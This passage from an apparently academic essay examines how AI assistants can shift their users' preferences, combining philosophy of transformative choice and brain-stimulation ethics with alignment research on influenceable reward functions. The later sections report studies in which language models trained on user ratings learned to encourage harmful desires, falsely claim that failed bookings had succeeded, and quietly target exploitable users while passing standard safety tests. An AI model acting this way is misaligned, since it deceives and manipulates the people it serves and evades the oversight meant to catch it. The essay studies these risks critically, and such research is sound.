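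A person's later approval of a change may be no reason to make it, even if they are neither confused nor misinformed. Pettigrew adapts an example from Elizabeth Harman in which a woman called Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she had that child rather than another. Her future gladness is predictable and sincere, but it gives her no good reason to conceive now.

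Requiring approval both before and after the change would rule out the government's campaign, since the man did not want to adopt before it. Pettigrew thinks this requirement fails too, because it would also rule out some good influences, such as a teacher who gets a reluctant child to love the piano.

The later person may also depend on the choice, so there may be no single later person to consult. Pettigrew imagines a novelist, Cheragh, whose standards will rise if she writes her book. If she writes it, it won't meet her new standards and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. An assistant that influenced such a choice would be choosing which later person judges it, and it could choose one who is easy to please.

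June's Mara has a strong claim over what happens next because she has to live her new life. The man whom the government tricked into adopting a child should certainly not give the child up for that reason. Similarly, if Mara now wants to see her friends once a fortnight, the assistant should not nag her to see them twice a week. But her right to decide her future does not mean that her approval clears the assistant of past wrongdoing. Much of the dispute between the earlier and the later person goes away once we separate what the assistant should do now from whether it has behaved acceptably.

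After the change, the Dutch patient had to live on the psychiatric ward, but while manic he could not competently judge whether he should be there. Anyone who gives authority to the later person must therefore also require that this person can still judge competently. Neither the earlier nor the later person has authority simply because of when they judge.

### Wanting only what one can get

*Adaptive preferences* are preferences formed by adjusting to limited options. The philosopher Jon Elster made the idea famous in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we judged the fox's situation by his later preferences, we would conclude that he had lost nothing. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship that applies the same reasoning to people. If women in an unequal society say they do not want paid work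 or much say at home, their answers may reflect the options they had.

The concept is easy to misuse, though. Many people who become disabled report after a while that their lives are good. An outsider might dismiss these reports as sour grapes even when the people have discovered things worth valuing that the outsider knows nothing about, because discovery can look like resignation from outside.

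Elster's account offers some help by distinguishing two ways of adapting to what is out of reach. The fox comes to think less of the grapes without noticing that his preference has changed. A person can instead accept that she can't have something, continue to value it, and deliberately build a life around other things. We can also ask what the person would want if the option came back. If Mara's friends have moved away but she would gladly see them twice a week if they returned, she has changed her plans but kept her goal. If they live nearby and she has come to think that seeing them isn't worth the effort, we should look harder at why.

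AI systems add a complication that is missing from the fable of the fox and the grapes, where no adviser benefits from the fox staying away from the grapes. An assistant that fills a user's evenings leaves less time for friends, and it also takes part in the conversations in which the user decides how much friends matter.

### Counting every self

Pettigrew's own answer is to let all of a person's selves count. He treats a person as something like a committee whose members hold office at different times. If the current member decided everything by their own values, the others would have a fair complaint. So the person should average how much each self values an option, giving each self a weight:

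*U*(option) = *w*₁*U*₁(option) + *w*₂*U*₂(option) + …

*U*₁ is the value that one self gives the option, *w*₁ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Pettigrew averages only values this way. The person uses only their current beliefs, since these should already take account of the available evidence.

One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between a job in the police and one in conservation. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work. She would find police work frustrating now, but people tend to absorb the values of their workplace, so after a few years she would fit in well. The numbers below are invented.

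| Job | Value to Aneri now | Value to Aneri after some years in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 7 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 |

If her present self has weight *w*, joining the police is worth 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 4*w*. Conservation is worth 6 whatever the weight. With equal weights, joining the police is worth 5, so she should choose conservation. She should join the police only if her present self's weight is below 0.25. She may also be unsure whether the job would change her. With equal weights and an 80% chance that it would, joining the police is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6.

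The answer therefore depends on how much weight each self gets, and it is hard to say how much that should be. Pettigrew asks whether the present self should get extra weight, and whether past selves should get any. Another of his characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician but recently lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. If weight depended on how long she had held each set of values, she might have to join a band even though she no longer cares about music. But if past selves got no weight, it would be hard to explain why anyone should respect the earlier Margo's wishes.

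Averaging also assumes that a person's different selves measure value on the same scale. Some philosophers doubt that we can compare value between people, and the same doubt applies to one person at different times. Mara's two ratings of her social life, for instance, may not be comparable.

Averaging has a more serious weakness when an outside party can shape the later selves. Suppose the police force found a way to make recruits adore the job, so that Aneri's later self would value it at 10 rather than 7. With equal weights, police work would then score 6.5 and beat conservation. The score would rise only because the force had changed her later self's preferences, even though the work was no better and her present self liked it no more.

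The same thing could happen with a patient whose stimulator lifts his mood. One patient with Parkinson's had far better mood scores on the settings that made him grab people, and the Dutch patient might well have rated life on the ward very highly while manic. To avoid being misled, we would have to give less weight to selves that came about in the wrong way, but we can't set those weights until we know which ways are wrong. Counting both Mara's January self and her June self is a sensible way to make plans when nobody has manipulated her, but we can't use it to find out whether anybody has.

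### How the change came about

On the remaining view, neither Mara's judgement in January nor her judgement in June has authority in itself, and we should ask how her judgement changed. The view's main premises are that people can change their goals in better and worse ways, and that we can tell the better ways from the worse without first deciding which goals are best.

In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) offer the most developed account of this kind for patients whose brain stimulation devices are set by doctors. They describe a person's true self as the values and rational beliefs that fit together and tend to last. On their account, a change is authentic if the person can make sense of it in the light of values they held before and kept throughout. In *A Christmas Carol*, for example, the ghosts show Scrooge that he will die alone and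 despised. He already thinks such a death is bad, so he can see a reason to stop being a miser. Someone might replace all their values over a lifetime, but each change must make sense in the light of other values they still hold.

Pugh and colleagues distinguish changes in traits from changes in values. A 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became hypersexual after stimulation and could not control his unwanted urges. His traits had changed, but he could still weigh this side effect against the benefits of the treatment. They consider apathy worse because it affects the values a patient would use to decide. If an apathetic patient wants to continue treatment because they no longer care about its effects, doctors should give that preference much less weight, especially if the patient wants something different with the stimulator off.

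Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope have criticised accounts of authenticity that rely on a person's reflective approval. They argue that someone struggling to work out which desires are really theirs learns little from hearing that whatever they endorse will be authentic. Pugh and colleagues reply that authenticity, on their account, depends not only on approval at a single moment but also on whether that approval belongs to a set of values with a history the person can follow. They admit that this gives no easy answer when someone has two coherent sets of values, as some people with anorexia do, because any value the person might use to choose between the sets already belongs to one of them.

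Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill suggest that in such cases we should favour the values most people would consider reasonable. Pugh and colleagues object that this could turn other people's views about what is good for a patient into claims about who the patient really is. Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, traces the same worry to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who warned that people could justify almost any coercion by saying it served someone's true self. An assistant's makers could easily make the same claim about its users.

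I think the account has a different problem with conversational AI. Suppose Mara's assistant tells her, truthfully, that she sleeps better when she stays in. Later it says she seems calmer after an evening alone, and later still that one close friendship can matter more than several weak ones. She accepts each point for reasons she already had, so she can make sense of every step. But the assistant chose which reasons to raise and which to leave out. A stimulator cannot do this because it does not give reasons.

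*Losing Meaning* (Leuenberger, 2021) helps to explain why such changes could go unnoticed. A direct intervention, such as a drug or a stimulator, acts on the brain without going through the person's reasoning, while an indirect one, such as a conversation, works through it. People are more likely to see a change as mere biochemistry if it was sudden, had an obvious physical cause and involved little participation from them. Sam, for example, recovered from depression on Prozac but lost the rough edges he had long defended as his style. He came to see them as part of an illness, and he felt this as a loss. A user whom a chatbot changes gradually through discussion is likely to find the change meaningful, but that reflects the psychological process behind the change and doesn't show whose interests it served.

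Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) applies the idea of an acceptable process to AI. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. *The Value Change Problem*, a longer series of posts, makes the same case. If Mara had changed her mind for good reasons, an assistant that held her to her January list would be preventing a legitimate change.

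Ammann's provisional test is how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who suspects that jazz is worth appreciating and spends weeks listening to it has directed the change, while a cult member whose group uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz has not. A person whose video feed gradually makes them a jazz fan falls in between. The test seems right for these cases but is too strict for children, who do not direct most of their upbringing. Mara passes part of the test because she could stop using her assistant whenever she liked, but she could redirect the change only if she knew it was happening.

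Kanwal and Tran set out more specific conditions. Besides later endorsement and limited conflict between layers of preference, they would limit how far and how fast a system moves a person's preferences:

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ*ₜ* ≤ *B*, and each Δ ≤ δ

Each Δ is the distance, at one time, between the person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences on some comparison course. *B* limits the total of these distances, and δ limits each one. The comparison course can include other help, such as a human tutor in place of an AI tutor.

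They also require that a system not make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate. Mara's assistant would break this condition if it left her wrongly thinking that her friends were tired of her. If a system is unsure what a person wants, it should keep their options open rather than commit them to its best guess.

These conditions are useful because each could fail separately, so an assistant could not pass just by getting its user to approve. But a limit on the size of a change does not distinguish recovery from manipulation. Some people whose obsessive-compulsive disorder improved with brain stimulation changed enormously and were glad of it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements. Their endorsement condition also relies entirely on the person's final preferences, so it has the same problem as the case of the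 grateful parent unless the other conditions prevent it.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, would protect people's ability to choose goals, whichever goals they now hold. They define agency as the future availability of goals that are good for a person and that the person can actually achieve. Total agency is the sum of the values of these goals:

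*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*gₙ*)

Here *f*(*g*) combines how much a goal contributes to the person's wellbeing with how able they are to reach it. A simple sum would let a large gain on one goal make up for losing another completely. To prevent this, the formula multiplies the value of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor.

Suppose Mara's goals of sleep, study and friendship each had a value of 5 in January, and by June the values are 10, 1 and 4. The total is 15 both times. A penalty factor of 0.5 on the goals that declined reduces the June total to 10 + 0.5 + 2 = 12.5, so the assistant gets a worse result even though her sleep has improved a great deal.

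Mitelut and colleagues also ran simple simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions with the same long-run reward. When the value of each action drifted at random, the person went on using all four. They then added an AI that recommended whichever action it estimated the person valued most and slightly raised that action's value. This increase was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but after 10,000 steps the person chose one action almost every time.

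In the simulations, holding the AI's picture of the person's values constant from the start reduced the narrowing but did not prevent it. This counts against the idea that an assistant is safe if it sticks to a user's earlier goals. A rule that stopped the AI from pushing the value of any action too low preserved more variety. But these are toy models, and the researchers built in the feedback that causes the narrowing, so the results show how small nudges could add up without showing that real assistants have this effect.

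Having fewer options is not always a loss. People give up options when they marry, have children or install an app to limit their time online, and an assistant that kept every alternative attractive would make commitment harder. Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote wellbeing, so someone has to decide which goals do. They want AI systems to take on more of this evaluation, because people may not notice that they are losing agency. But the system being checked would then help decide whether it had done harm.

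The Dutch patient's case shows how hard it can be to count options. With the stimulator off, he could think about any goal but pursue very few. With it on, he could move about and look after himself but could not competently revise his goals. The account of Pugh and colleagues supports his choice, because wanting to move is an intelligible reason to accept stimulation. The choice is harder to defend if the ability to reconsider matters most. Glannon's proposal to ask him again later would have partly addressed that concern.

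An acceptable process seems to me the best standard for judging the assistant's past behaviour towards Mara. Under this standard, she can still learn that her course was a mistake, and the assistant cannot use her contentment as an excuse. But we would need to know much that her two lists leave out, such as what the assistant told her, what it omitted and whether she could see what it was doing.

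### What consent can cover

Consent might seem to settle these disputes, because a person who agrees to a change has no obvious complaint about it. Part of Lavazza's definition of mental integrity is that nobody may, without a person's consent, read, spread or alter their mental states and brain data in order to influence that person. Consent can also connect a person's earlier and later goals. Pugh and colleagues discuss a patient with anorexia who agrees to brain stimulation because she wants to care less about having a low weight. If the treatment works, her new attitude makes sense given her earlier wish to change, even if she doesn't understand how the stimulation produced it.

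That patient consented to a change of goals and not just to a procedure, so she had to know roughly which goal would change and in which direction. People can also consent to known risks, to adjustments within set limits and to someone else making those adjustments. They can even agree to let others override them during an illness, as people with bipolar disorder do when they write self-binding directives.

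It is much harder to consent to changes that nobody foresees. Tesink et al. (2026), in *Closed-loop neurotechnologies, agency and mental interference*, point out that AI-driven brain devices may interfere with the mind in unforeseen ways, which might infringe the rights of a user who has not consented. They add that this may depend on whether the device counts as a moral agent separate from its user, since otherwise it arguably cannot infringe anyone's rights. A chatbot company's responsibility is clearer, but users who accept its terms have the same difficulty knowing what they are agreeing to.

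A doctor can tell a patient how often a treatment changes people's priorities, but Paul's work suggests that no amount of disclosure can convey what it will be like to have the new ones. The patient can accept this uncertainty, much as people do when they decide to have children. The patient's consent then covers taking the risk, but it doesn't show that they would have approved of the result.

Consent at the start also can't settle whether the system should continue. If Parfit is right about what most people believe, someone of sound mind can always withdraw consent, whatever they promised earlier. Renewed consent matters too, but it has the same weakness as a satisfaction rating if the system has changed the person's standards. In that case, it makes sense to ask the person again in a different state, either with the stimulator off, if that is safe, or after a period without the assistant.

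When Mara set up her assistant in January, she agreed to prompts about sleep, study and friends, but not to needing her friends less. If by June she prefers to see them once a fortnight, she is entitled to live that way, but that preference doesn't count as consent from the person she was in January.

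## How an assistant's objective can reward it for changing the user

An assistant's training can reward it for changing its user even if nobody intended this. If a company trains Mara's assistant to raise her rating of her social life, the assistant can earn reward by helping her see more of her friends, but also by lowering what she expects of them. If her standards change between January and June, the company also has to decide which ones to judge the assistant by. If it doesn't decide this explicitly, its choice of training method will determine which standards are used.

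In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an AI system would do under eight answers to this question. They found that each answer either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it can do very little.

### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the system takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the system receives a reward. A rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward function, which scores each step, never changes.

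In the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* of Carroll and colleagues, the reward function can change because the person can. The model adds the person's cognitive state, which includes anything in them that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. In symbols, the model consists of

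(*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*)

*S* is the set of states of the outside world, Θ the set of cognitive states and *A* the set of actions. *T* gives the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. *R*(*x*; θ) is the score the person gives to a step *x* when they are in cognitive state θ. They may be in a different state when the step happens. For example, someone can judge today what an assistant should do for them next year, including if they have changed their mind by then.

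In practice, *R* is whatever a training method would infer from the person's feedback at the time, so it mixes lasting preferences with moods, mistakes and biases. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a reliable way to separate the lasting preferences from the rest. A change in the reward function can therefore come from a new belief or a bad night's sleep rather than a change in the person's goals.

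### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob has two possible cognitive states. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions differently in each state.

| Who is judging | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
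| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to start believing them, but as a conspiracy theorist he wants it always to show them, even if he were to stop. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when there is no single policy that the person would judge best in every cognitive state they could reach.

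Now suppose that the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, and that Bob scores each step as he is at the time. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because Bob is still in his natural state. Each later one earns 100. Over *n* steps, the totals are:

showing theories every time: −100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100*n* − 200

doing nothing every time: 10*n*

| Number of steps | Showing theories | Doing nothing |
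|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The system's *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps over which it adds up its reward. When the horizon is longer than two steps, the policy that earns the most reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

To say that the system influenced Bob, we need to know how he would have developed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an *inaction policy*, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if

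*P*(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ *P*(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

A policy influences a person if the likely course of the person's cognitive states differs from what it would be if the system did nothing. An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This definition is broader than some earlier ones because it includes side effects, so it applies even if the change in the person does not itself increase the system's reward.

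The argument that converting Bob is the best outcome, because he gains more than he loses, assumes that his scores in the two states are on the same scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person gives inaction 5 and influence 0 in their original state, and inaction 25 and influence 20 once influenced. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states. But because everything scores higher in the influenced state, a system that adds up the scores will influence the person at every step except the last. Bob could try to protect himself by reporting −10,000 instead of −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he could exaggerate just as much in the other direction.

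Bob's table also fits a much more sympathetic case if we replace "showing conspiracy theories" with "nudging". Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She does not want nudges when she is tired. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she does want them, even for future occasions when she will be tired.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the other system to convert Bob. No objective that depends only on the model's mathematical structure can match both preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider the reply that the model must be missing something and designers should add whatever distinguishes the two cases. They agree in principle but expect it would be very hard to get all the relevant information from people as scores. The example supports the view that we have to look at how a change came about,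 because the model's numbers don't include that.

### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

A natural remedy is to judge every step by the person's initial reward function. The system then seems to gain nothing by changing the person, because the scores they would give later don't count. If Bob starts in his natural state, this works, and the system leaves him alone.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers find out what he wants, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he returns to his natural state by chance, the system will convert him again, even though he now objects. Asking Bob every few months what he wants may not free him from this lock-in, because as a conspiracy theorist he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic example in which designers train a therapy chatbot on the preferences of Charlie,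 who currently approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns even if Charlie was about to question them.

Lock-in can also happen when an assistant keeps learning about its user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal assistants continually update a picture of their values. The picture, *M*, moves towards the user's current values, *V*, at a learning rate λ. But the user relies on the assistant, so their values also move towards the picture, with strength α:

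*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + λ(*V*ₜ − *M*ₜ)

change in *V* caused by the assistant = α(*M*ₜ − *V*ₜ)

Because *M* is built from the past, the assistant pulls its user backwards. Users also learn from their surroundings, at a rate *w*, which values suit the conditions they live in. Suppose those conditions shift at a steady speed *v*, and leave out random changes and the influence of other people. The equations then imply that the user's values trail behind by

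(*v* / *w*)(1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, the gap would be *v*/*w*, so an assistant that pulls as strongly as it learns (α = λ) doubles it. The simulations by Tomašev and colleagues also show that a constant pull can keep people from adapting in time, and suggest that a more adaptive form of alignment would reduce this risk.

This result depends on assumptions that no one has tested on real users. In the model, assistants pull people towards their past values, and one set of values is best for each environment, so someone who rightly resists a social trend counts as lagging behind. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be morally necessary.

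An assistant judged by the user's initial reward function can also change the user in a direction the initial user never asked for. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. But once he lives as a poet, he will come to hate that life.

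An assistant that serves Derek's earlier goal will push him into poetry and keep him there, although by then he scores every step at −10. The assistant gains nothing from changing what he wants, but every policy that is best by his initial judgement does so, because the life he asked for has that effect. By the definition above, the objective therefore creates an incentive to influence him. Derek said he would accept being unhappy, so his unhappiness alone might not show that the assistant served him badly. The bigger problem is that he no longer has the ambition that made him willing to accept it.

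### Eight objectives compared

The table sets out the eight objectives. In the formulas, θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step *t*, θ₀ their state at the start and θₙ their state at the end. θ′ₜ is the state they would have been in at step *t* under inaction, and θᵖ is a state the designers have chosen as the right one to judge by. The sums run over all steps, and the system maximises their expected value.

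| Objective | Formula | Whose judgement it uses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*(*x*ₜ; θₜ) | The person as they are at each step | Rewards moving the person into a state that gives higher scores |
| Final reward | Σ *R*(*x*ₜ; θₙ) | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, and converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | Σ *R*(*x*ₜ; θ₀) | The person at the start | Causes lock-in, and pushes Derek into poetry |
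| Natural shifts reward | Σ *R*(*x*ₜ; θ′ₜ) | The person as they would have been without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry, and gives no weight to better judgement gained through the system |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *R*(*x*ₜ; θₜ), using only policies that do not influence the person | The person as they are at each step | Rules out helpful influence, and often allows only inaction |
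| Myopic reward | *R*(*x*ₜ; θₜ), one step at a time | The person now | Overlooks later harm, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ *R*(*x*ₜ; θᵖ) | The version of the person that designers choose | Requires a contested choice, and can still move the person away from the chosen state |
| ParetoUD | For every θ, Σ *R*(*x*ₜ; θ) must be at least as high as under inaction | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Often allows only inaction |

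(If several policies pass the ParetoUD test, the system must choose one that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.)

Each objective has arguments in its favor, and the philosophical arguments for the earlier and later person apply here too. Final reward, for example, fits the idea that people judge best in hindsight. But suppose Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. If its training rewards her eventual satisfaction, the assistant may earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat fast food without guilt and be sincerely satisfied.

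Carroll and colleagues argue that designers already use several of these objectives without naming them. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to real-time reward, because each click or view reflects the user's state at that moment. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished replies. This resembles final reward, but it also resembles myopic reward if each reply counts as a single step.

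These matches are rough because they assume, for instance, that the system can identify a person's cognitive state and that different people change in the same ways. Real training combines feedback from many people in many states, so it probably doesn't follow any of the eight objectives exactly. Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect that an accidental mixture of objectives would strike a better balance than those in the table.

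### Short and long horizons

A shorter horizon helps in some cases. In Bob's example, a system with a horizon of two steps would not influence him. Such a system cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten steps, and it has less time to recover any reward it gives up at the start to influence the user.

However, a short horizon can also leave out long-term costs. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a misleading headline gets a better immediate response than ordinary news but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A system optimized only for the next click will show the headline, which a system with a longer horizon would avoid. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

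With a longer horizon, the system can gain reward from other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove this for settings with two cognitive states where the person cannot return to the original state. If the long-run average score is higher after the change than the best average without it, real-time reward creates an incentive to cause that change once the horizon is long enough. A feed with a longer horizon might therefore stop showing misleading headlines but learn to addict its users.

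The same form of influence can become worthwhile as the horizon grows, then stop being worthwhile as it grows further. In one constructed example, influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence earns more in total than inaction for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and less for all others, so a designer could create an incentive to influence the user by lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 steps or by shortening it from 20 to 10.

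It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Carroll and colleagues show that a recommender choosing one video at a time can gradually approach the policy that a system planning the whole session would learn. This happens if it picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, its predictions are accurate, and engineers keep retraining it on the results. Real platforms change constantly and filter what they recommend, which may weaken the effect.

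How far ahead users plan also matters. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models users whose deliberate side decides whether to open something and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. Users who plan far enough ahead can teach an engagement-driven algorithm their true interests by being selective about what they open. Those who don't end up aligned with the algorithm's objective instead. Users may need to plan a long way ahead to avoid this, but Shirali finds that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can considerably reduce how far. This is a mathematical result about idealised users, but it suggests a simple feature that a platform could try.

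### Giving every version of the person a veto

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is meant to allow good influence without anyone having to define it. It accepts a policy only if, in every cognitive state the person could reach, they would score it at least as highly as inaction.

This works when all versions of the person agree that something is better than the status quo. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to choose either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career was chosen, but the present Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, although doing so will change what Taylor wants.

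Such agreement is rare in the other examples, and a single dissenting version of the person is enough to block a policy, however strongly the others favour it. Bob in his natural state scores any exposure to conspiracy theories below inaction, so the system must do nothing. But Diana when tired has exactly the same scores, so the trainer must never nudge her either. Derek's assistant may not encourage him to write.

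ParetoUD compares every action with inaction, so inaction always passes. The test therefore favours leaving people as they are, even when they are doing badly. If Diana's health were getting worse, she might later regret that her tired self had a veto. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, designers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. This advice is reasonable for Bob's system but less convincing for Diana's trainer.

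### What inaction means and which states count

Most of these definitions require a clear idea of what it would mean for the system to do nothing, and for many systems there isn't one. A news feed, for example, has to show something when a person opens it. In the example about misleading headlines, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a feed that ranked items by readers' votes might show it. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If misleading headlines were the default, showing ordinary news would count as influence.

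Inaction is easier to define for a brain stimulator because it has an off switch, but inaction is not neutral. The Dutch patient could not leave his bed when his stimulator was off. With a chatbot, it also matters when the inaction begins, since switching Mara's assistant off in June would not undo the effects of its first six months. The model compares the system with one that did nothing from the start, but no one can directly observe how a person who has used the system would have turned out under that comparison.

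Carroll and colleagues reply that if inaction is especially hard to define, designers should be more careful about influence. That seems right, but a designer who uses ParetoUD or the natural shifts objective still has to choose a baseline, and that choice can determine which policies pass.

The other major assumption is that the cognitive states that count are the ones the person could reach, meaning those that at least one policy would produce with some probability. These include states that only manipulation could produce, so ParetoUD gives a veto to versions of the person that a decent assistant would never bring about. The assumption also makes the test depend on what the system can do. If an update let an assistant induce a strange new state of mind, a harmless policy could fail because a person in that state would object to it.

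The assumption leaves out states that people aspire to but cannot reach, such as being fully informed and perfectly calm. Some philosophers think a person's judgement in these states should count most. Including them would add more vetoes to ParetoUD, and someone would have to decide what an ideal version of the person would want. The model also gives people no direct way to object to a kind of change. Bob can give conspiracy theories a low score, but he cannot score the change from one reward function to another.

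### Systems trained on user feedback

These examples show what an objective would reward, but training might not find the rewarded policy. Researchers have tested this mostly with simulated users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues inferred simulated users' preferences from their histories and modelled how those preferences would change in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that recommenders can have incentives to influence people in harmful ways, then look for similar problems in language models.

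The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the process with more simulated users.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
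|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Support for the temptation | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Having gone ahead and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
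| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

The conversations with undecided users come closest to Bob's situation, because the model received more reward by first changing what the user did. But the researchers designed these users to enjoy the harmful act and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In the therapy-style chats, the model mostly encouraged desires that users already had. Each conversation in the main experiments was only one or two exchanges long, so the results show that a model can learn manipulative ways to raise its ratings during training, but not that it can change a person's goals over months.

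Many real users would object to such replies, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated therapy users easy to exploit. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful desires, while treating everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference from the original model. A company that checked only average behaviour could easily miss this.

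Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. In the therapy-style chats, adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the assistant's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using a separate model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

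In written reasoning that users did not see, the trained models almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. So an assistant's explanation of why it is steering someone may be poor evidence of what its training rewarded.

Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw little extra harm. But training was unstable at that length, so they concluded that their method was too weak to test whether long horizons are dangerous.

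The lack of real users is a more serious limitation. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studied language models trained to win over simulated audiences, points out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. Such knowledge would probably help a user catch a false booking confirmation, but it would help less if an assistant slowly lowered what someone expected of their friends, because no outside fact would contradict the lower expectations.

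Personalisation could make the problem worse. Paid raters usually judge replies from a model that knows nothing about them, so the model can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. An assistant that remembers its user could also learn what works on that person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually turns its own objectives into its user's preferences while appearing to serve them. The paper argues that this could happen but does not report a case of it.

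Raw ratings may also be more dangerous than the signals that companies use in practice. Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, which scores its replies. *Who's in Charge?* tested such a model by generating several replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selecting the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies imitates stronger training. The preference model did not strongly favour replies that could disempower users, although users' ratings had suggested that it might. But the researchers warn that a preference model may not reliably reduce such replies if its training data mostly capture satisfaction in the moment.

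An assistant's instructions can also be a poor guide to its objective. Companies sometimes write in a prompt that user satisfaction is the assistant's main measure of success. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested such statements in four tasks and found that they did not shift the models' behaviour unless the researchers also changed the underlying rewards. The statements only repeated objectives the models already had, so an instruction to pursue something new might have more effect. Even so, what an assistant's training rewarded is a better guide than its instructions to whether it gains from changing its user.

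### Attempted repairs

One way to remove the incentive is to stop the system from steering the evidence about what people want. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied systems that learn their reward function while acting on it. They compare such a system to a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 points if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 point if medicine is the goal. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so the child can score more points by choosing to ask the mother.

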